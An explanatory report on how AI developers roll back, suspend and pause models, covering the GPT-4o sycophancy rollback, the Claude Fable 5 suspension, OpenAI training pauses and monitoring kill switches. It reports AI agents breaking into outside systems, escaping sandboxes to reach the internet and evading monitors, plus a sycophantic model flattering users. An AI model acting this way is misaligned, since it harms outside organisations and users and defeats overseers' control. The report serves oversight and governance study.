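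He acknowledges several limitations. Audits add work and can slow a company down. Senior managers may gain influence over the auditors despite the formal separation. Auditors can also report only the weaknesses they can recognize, which is a serious difficulty because developers themselves are unsure how to test their models. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedure for finding sandbagging without knowing whether the procedure works.

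Both companies have parts of such a system. Anthropic regularly reviews how it carries out its policy, in addition to the yearly outside review, but the policy does not specify that the internal reviewers report to the Board. OpenAI relies on legal and compliance reviews, and its legal department helps decide when to reassess the governance framework. Schuett's auditors would differ mainly in reporting to the directors, who could act on a finding even if management preferred not to.

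## Restricting, withdrawing or rolling back a released model

Developers approve releases on incomplete evidence, so they also need a way to act on what they learn afterwards. The first full proposal for this was *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization. *Deployment corrections* gives two reasons why tests before release are not enough. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems. A model can also become more dangerous after release, because people find better tools and prompts for it or the developer adds small updates without assessing them.

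O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections", much as security teams do for break-ins. These corrections require the developer to control access to the model, so the proposal covers only hosted models.

### From a filter change to a suspension

The proposal lists 20 corrections, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. It has no separate entry for changing a model's instructions or returning to an earlier version, the two steps OpenAI took when an update to GPT-4o went wrong in 2025. The table includes both and lists the actions from mildest to strongest.

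| Action | What must be ready beforehand | What it can break for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a filter | Logs that show the fault, and a set of harmless requests to test the patch on | Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Change the model's instructions | A way to test new wording and send it out quickly | Tone, format and habits that customers rely on |
| Limit features or users | Verified accounts, a switch for each feature, and a list of customers who must keep access | Any work that uses the feature, and heavy users' access |
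| Return to an earlier version | A stored version without the fault, and the computing capacity to run it | Improvements in the new version, and anything customers built on them |
| Suspend the model | A substitute model, a way to reach customers, and conditions for restoring service | Every application that has no substitute |

A filter is often the quickest thing to change because the model itself stays the same. The difficulty is deciding how much harmless traffic to block along with the harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block some requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the filter tends to reach only them and not the dangerous material beyond. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more ordinary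 work.

A developer can also quickly change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it may reduce a fault without removing it. Retraining takes longer and has a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback may steer a model away from dangerous answers while leaving the underlying ability in place.

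A developer can limit who uses a model, how much they use it, or what the model can do. It might cap prompts per hour, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or prevent the model from browsing the web. An allowlist, which names users who keep access when others lose it, is useful when the developer can't tell who is misusing the model. The developer has to draw up the list beforehand, since it won't have time to check thousands of customers during an emergency.

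O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some people use them to destabilize a small country and steal trade secrets. The company learns of this from journalists. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months finding the culprits before raising the limit again. The model's weights never changed, so returning to an earlier version would not have helped.

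A rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If the developer isn't sure, it may have to withdraw several versions at once. The developer also needs enough hardware to move millions of users back without interrupting the service, and moving them takes time even when the old version is ready.

Suspension is the most disruptive action, because customers' applications may stop working and some customers may move to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries, suspending a model could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. They contrast this with two early withdrawals that caused users little disruption. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either.

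In a second invented case, attackers overcome a company's filters faster than its staff can repair them. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it cuts off everyone.

### How delay and staged release affect the damage

The damage from a fault depends on how often it occurs, how much traffic goes to the faulty version and how long that continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault hits 1 session in 100,000 and a service handles a million sessions an hour. The fault then hits 10 sessions an hour. If the developer takes 72 hours to detect it, decide what to do and reverse the update, the total is 720 sessions:

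1,000,000 × (1/100,000) × 72 = 720

If only 5% of traffic went to the new version, the total would be 36. This is the main argument for releasing an update in stages.

The figure of 36 is right only if staff notice the fault just as quickly when fewer people have the new version. They may not if they rely on complaints. Suppose that detection took 48 of the 72 hours because staff recognized the pattern only once the fault had affected 480 sessions. With 5% of traffic, the fault would affect one session every two hours and take 960 hours, or 40 days, to reach 480. The remaining 24 hours would add 12 more, for a total of 492. The staged release would then have spared 228 sessions instead of 684. Staging therefore works much better when monitoring can identify a fault from a handful of cases.

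A partial repair can also help while the developer prepares a full one. If staff changed the system prompt after 48 hours and this prevented 80% of the remaining faults, the last 24 hours would add 48 affected sessions instead of 240, and the total at full traffic would fall from 720 to 528.

These totals give every affected session equal weight. A single session in which an agent attacks a hospital's network could do more harm than 720 in which a chatbot gives a foolish answer, so a developer can't set one acceptable number of affected sessions for all faults.

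### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reversed it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

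The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

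OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a kind of staged release. It failed to stop the update because it measured whether users liked the model, and users can like a model because it is sycophantic. Testing the update on more people in the same way would probably have given the same result with greater statistical confidence.

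The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and users' reactions. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

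Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a Tuesday post in which Altman wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day. The problem took longer to notice than to fix, even though it was common enough that many users complained. A rare fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

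OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

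These promises all dealt with testing, approving and announcing updates. OpenAI did not announce a trigger for the next rollback or a time limit for completing it. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which also concerned behavior, is consistent with the first promise.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Withdrawing a familiar model can also cause trouble. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested. Some had built their routines around the old model, and others had become attached to its manner. Within about a day, Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

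The August episode shows that the difficulty of removing a model depends partly on how long people have used it. In April, users lost a version that was only a few days old and got a familiar one back. By August, some had relied on GPT-4o for more than a year. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that such dependence would grow, and that customers and shareholders would put more pressure on developers to leave models in place. However, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so the episode does not show that it would have reversed a withdrawal made for safety reasons.

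The protests are hard to weigh as evidence of harm because they don't show how many people suffered a real loss. Attachment to a model can also be a reason for concern, since some of the people most upset by a withdrawal may be those whom a sycophantic model could harm most. After the April rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it needed to treat this use with great care.

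Developers can make a planned retirement less disruptive by giving customers notice and running the old and new models side by side for a while. Because developers can't give notice of an emergency withdrawal, customers need a substitute that already works.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic disabled both after an order from the US government.

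#### Who ordered it, and why

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Amodei dated 12 June. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic would need a license before it gave any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the rule covered the company's own foreign employees and that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

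Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Few consumer services could have checked it at such short notice.

Press accounts differ on the reason for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, says officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The earlier Bloomberg account, also based on a copy, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both accounts could be accurate if the letter named a kind of risk without explaining why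 these models posed it.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, whom *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified as the government's source. After they bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, the model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from other companies, could produce the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce the danger, because anyone could have used another model for the same work. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

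The order was also surprising because, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted by Reuters, officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the deployment. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Reuters also cited experts who doubted that export controls apply to a model people use remotely. The Commerce Department had never before used this power, which dates from 2018.

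#### What it broke

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, explains that a suspension can affect a company whose staff never chose the model by name. Fable 5 might be built into the company's sales platform or coding tool, especially if the software automatically adopts the newest version. The firm advised clients to find every such connection, including model names that redirect to another model and settings that choose a substitute.

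Other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, but a customer might have needed to repeat its own tests before switching, or check that its contracts and industry rules allowed the substitute. The firm also recommended recording when access stopped and which model the customer switched to.

#### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, after daily contact with officials since the order. On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to some trusted partners. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it was the less restricted model. Its users were a short list of organizations that the government could approve, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

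On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring access the next day on its own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow once it could reconnect them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes these terms from Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

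During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did consider the old safeguards that strong, weak safeguards alone do not explain the order well.

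Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a filter patch, the mildest action in the table above. If the bypass had been dangerous, the company might have needed to take the model offline for some time while it built the patch. Anthropic said the bypass was not dangerous. Customers bore most of the disruption from the 18-day suspension, which a patch might have made unnecessary. The government did gain a promise of closer cooperation, which a patch alone would not have secured.

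### What triggers a correction, and who can order one

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious a bypass must be before anyone withdraws a model. Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
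- How little skill and effort does someone need to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question. The company promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a bypass in the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It also planned to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The draft does not specify when Anthropic would respond with a suspension or who would order it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not name anyone who can reverse a decision to deploy.

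OpenAI summarizes its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, staff, customers, regulators or the press. Staff then judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams, who investigate and act if necessary. The summary does not set a level of harm at which OpenAI must roll back a model, nor does it name a person who may order a rollback.

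For models covered by European law, OpenAI's framework requires the company to reassess a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting them no longer holds. A serious incident could provide such grounds. OpenAI must also update its report as appropriate. The reassessment may or may not lead to a withdrawal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to giving someone the authority to roll back a model. Altman or his designee decides on deployments, so it seems either could order a rollback. The framework doesn't specify whether a manager on duty at the weekend should act before reaching one of them, and OpenAI didn't say who ordered the GPT-4o rollback.

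O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers settle these matters in advance. In their scheme, a security team watches for problems around the clock and reports serious ones to a senior executive. Some corrections happen automatically when a measurement crosses a set level, which suits faults that spread faster than people can meet. Staff can also act without such a signal, since no set of measurements will catch every problem.

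Companies have since adopted several parts of this:

- OpenAI has a response plan and teams to carry it out.
- OpenAI and Anthropic limit their most powerful cyber tools to vetted users.
- Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5's filters block to a substitute model.
- The draft severity scale is a step toward the shared industry standard that the proposal called for.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the proposal, because security teams in other industries already worked in similar ways. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the main categories and added that, to use them well, developers need fixed thresholds and continuous logs. It refers to the 2023 proposal as "our report", so it is not independent support.

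Published thresholds and a named decision-maker would help most when a company has reasons to hesitate. A developer that withdraws a model may lose money, damage its reputation, face legal claims and fall behind less careful rivals. If it has already announced the level of harm at which it will act, its executives have less room to reconsider when they face those consequences. But a threshold set too low would cause needless interruptions, and customers might move to a developer that had none.

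OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy for GPT-4o, so thresholds alone would not have been enough. Its staff acted on user feedback and their own judgment. A developer therefore also needs someone on duty with clear authority to reverse an update before any measurement confirms that it is harmful.

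## Stopping training and internal use

A rollback protects people who use a released model, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model that only the developer runs. Developers give their models tools during training, testing and staff work, and a model that can run code or reach other computers may damage the developer's own systems or those of outsiders who don't know it exists.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only OpenAI had, and the research model mainly drove the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

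Withholding the research model from the public did not protect Hugging Face. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A developer can also learn of such activity too late to stop the model. One agent gained access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June while looking for figures on public spending. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI didn't discover this until 11 August, nearly eight weeks later.

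OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development if a model under development reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The corresponding rule for the High level, one step down, applies to deployment.

### OpenAI's procedure for stopping a model

Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not monitor some other work with tools. On 18 August, it described a wider system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any written reasoning and the sequence of events.

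OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule favors stopping, because staff don't have to prove anything dangerous is happening. It still depends on people doing what the company expects. The first 30 minutes also begin only when the system flags a concern, which may be some time after the model has acted.

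The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all use with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors, so the increase across the whole company is unknown.

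The procedure worked badly on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff shut the run down by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the August rule applied to this alert, the run should have stopped roughly 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot.

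OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had rated the severity of some of them too low. Some alerts had also been misread. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside service at all. OpenAI revised its operating procedures after the incident.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. A job must register and receive an identifier before it can use a model. Each time the job requests output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a stop order takes effect, the job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model. *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*, in The Indian Express, reports that this can take up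 to 35 seconds after the order, because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

The design's strengths are that OpenAI does not have to rely on the job to shut itself down and that model output stops if Control Room fails. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has ordered the stop. In September, most of the delay came before the order. Under the August targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the order.

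日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work now stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. This would have helped in September if the monitors had correctly recognized what the agent had done.

#### Who may order a stop

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the order to Control Room as coming from "a person or monitoring system", without naming a role, while CIOL refers to a researcher. It is unclear whether any researcher can stop any job, whether a manager can overrule the order, and who may allow a stopped job to resume. The August procedure is more specific in that it identifies the teams that must respond.

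According to CIOL, OpenAI has also not disclosed how often it has used Control Room, how many false alarms have stopped a job, or any independent test results. Without the number of false alarms, outsiders can't tell how much pressure staff might face to ignore a warning. A system that often interrupts expensive research for no reason would be hard to keep at a sensitive setting.

### The pauses of 2026

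A stop order ends one job, but several times in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted a whole class of work or delayed its start. The table lists the main cases in order of announcement.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | New kinds of failure during staff use | Access to the model | Not given in OpenAI's summary | New tests, better alignment and monitoring of whole sessions |
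| OpenAI's training pause, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming |
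| Anthropic's training delay, announced 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Progress on safety and security that satisfies Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced 30 November | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days for each model | The end of the 14 days |

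#### Stops after a failure

OpenAI built its long-horizon model to work on difficult problems for long periods, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After pausing access, the company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and it restored only limited access. OpenAI says the user can let a paused session continue if the alarm was false. That leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished, whereas the August procedure brings in safety and security staff.

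Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

A second reason to stop work came on 7 August, when OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber abilities. The company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, so this restriction followed from a test result, not the breach. Of all the stops in 2026, this one was based most directly on a rule written in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right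 safeguards.

Both causes contributed to the two-week training pause. When OpenAI disclosed the pause, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied models' behavior in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

Three weeks later, the September incident contradicted OpenAI's written safety case for the training, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI first stopped the affected run and later decided on the wider pause. It resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the incident on 20 September, so the wider pause was probably somewhat shorter than the published figure of 11 days.

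Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the repaired environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. The company later reported that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, a weaker claim than having found no route at all. OpenAI said that it would not put the model from the September incident back into training.

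The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

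Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks in the summer. It reported the pause on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations. The pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks.

#### Anthropic's planned delay

Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training (the first stage of training) from November to January. He said that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

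Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also limited internal use of one model during testing and postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards.

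The 14-day rule is meant to give researchers time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic may still use the model for safety, security and alignment research during that period. Amodei called the rule an experiment and proposed that the law should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. He evidently thinks two weeks is too short as a general standard, though a company that waited three months when its rivals did not would give them a considerable advantage.

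### What the pauses cost, and who controlled them

Both companies say stopping was expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to frontier research from its new security requirements. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

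OpenAI's figures suggest that restricting one model reduces a developer's total use of computing power less than it may appear to. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power studied, and that the total fell by about 2%.

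OpenAI took this as a sign that a company can adopt new controls and still use its hardware productively. The Next Web saw it less favorably, as a restriction that slowed one model while the company as a whole kept computing. Both readings fit the data. If Astra was much more dangerous than the models that took its place, moving the work reduced the risk. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was asking the industry to slow AI development in general, and the move did little to achieve that.

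The companies controlled almost every part of these decisions. OpenAI decided that the September incident justified a wide pause, defined which models were "most capable", and judged when its repairs were good enough. Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied. The rule that restricted Astra in August also came from OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI assessed the model. The stops show that managers will interrupt valuable work under some conditions, but they are poor evidence of what managers would do if a danger were less visible or a rival were about to overtake the company.

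Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay also served its commercial interests. Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the stock rose about 7% that morning. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing.

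The same critic, Tech Trenches, also provides some evidence in Anthropic's favor. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and it listed the delay as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that the training schedule did change. The rise in the share price is also hard to interpret, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and some funds had to buy it. Anthropic had decided on the delay before the listing, though the timing of the essay may have been convenient.

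Amodei has replied to the general charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He wrote in October that it had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. That would be a larger sacrifice than the present six weeks, although this too rests on the company's account. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to check the start of pre-training and the use of new models during the 14 days, if its access covers the relevant records.

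Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that reactions to Amodei's first essay in September ranged from dismissing it as marketing before the share sale to demanding a complete halt. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company encourages a race to build superintelligence while trying to set an example.

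Amodei answers that a general halt is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wants regulators to be able to block training and internal deployment when they find the risk unacceptable. OpenAI has promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

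## Documents that support and disclose a release decision

Before a developer releases, delays or stops a model, its staff usually write an assessment to support the decision. They write some documents for the decision-makers and others for the public, often leaving details out of the public version. Outsiders usually see only the public documents, so it matters how closely these match what the decision-makers read.

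| Document | Author | Main reader | Timing | What the author may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | People who might use the model | At release | Anything, unless a law or policy requires it |
| System card | The developer | The public | At or near release | Details that the developer considers sensitive |
| Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | OpenAI's staff | The Safety Advisory Group | Before deployment | Other employees may receive only a summary |
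| Risk Report | Anthropic's internal experts | Anthropic's leaders, then its staff and the public | Every three to six months | Legally restricted, proprietary, dangerous or private details, in the public version |
| Model Report | The developer | The European Union's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the European market | Only what national security law requires |
| Safety case for training | OpenAI's training team | Senior leaders who can veto the run | Before a run starts or continues | Auditors should see enough to check it |

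### Model cards and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card would cover the model's intended uses, data, limitations and performance for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates separately by age and gender.

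This format suits a model with one narrow task. People use a frontier model for more purposes than a developer could list, and the harm it can do depends partly on the filters, monitoring and tools around it. A system card therefore covers the whole product and includes the developer's tests for severe risks. Google and xAI publish similar safety results under the title "model card", so a document's title does not reliably indicate its contents.

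In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about major deployments, including the scope of its testing and the results for each capability category it tracks. For models beyond a High threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It may summarize or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its internal reports, so readers can't compare them with the public version.

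Some public documents describe a company rather than a model. In April 2025, OpenAI answered a questionnaire on AI risk drawn up for the G7 countries. Other companies answer the same questions, so readers can compare their policies. The answers are little help in checking a particular release, and OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for test results.

### OpenAI's reports to its advisers

OpenAI's Capabilities Report includes the automated test results and anything that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group interprets them. If the model appears to have reached a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report.

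To prepare the second report, staff list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm. They match each with safeguards, choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and set a level it has to reach. The report covers these measurements, the residual risk and any important limitations of the evidence.

OpenAI considers harm by malicious users separately from harm that a model causes by itself. Against malicious users, it might claim that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, red-teamers' failure to get past a model's refusals supports the first claim but doesn't show that the company vets its customers properly.

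For a misaligned model, OpenAI might claim that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it consistently follows instructions, or that it can't reach the systems it would need to cause harm. The Hugging Face breach showed that the last claim can fail quickly when a model finds a way out of its environment.

OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, so one Safeguards Report can support several releases. A report stops applying if conditions change too much, for example because OpenAI publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. Reuse saves a lot of work for a company that releases models often, but a newer model may be better at evading a monitor that staff tested on an older one. OpenAI says it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

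OpenAI noted in 2025 that its two reports resembled two in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic has since adopted Risk Reports, and OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework may change its reports too.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

An Anthropic Risk Report assesses the company's models together as of a set date no more than 30 days before publication. According to Anthropic, it covers every public model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, those the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

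A schedule of three to six months could leave a powerful new model undocumented for a long time. Anthropic therefore has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analyzed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses much greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The company makes that determination itself, so a slow or overly optimistic assessment would delay the deadline.

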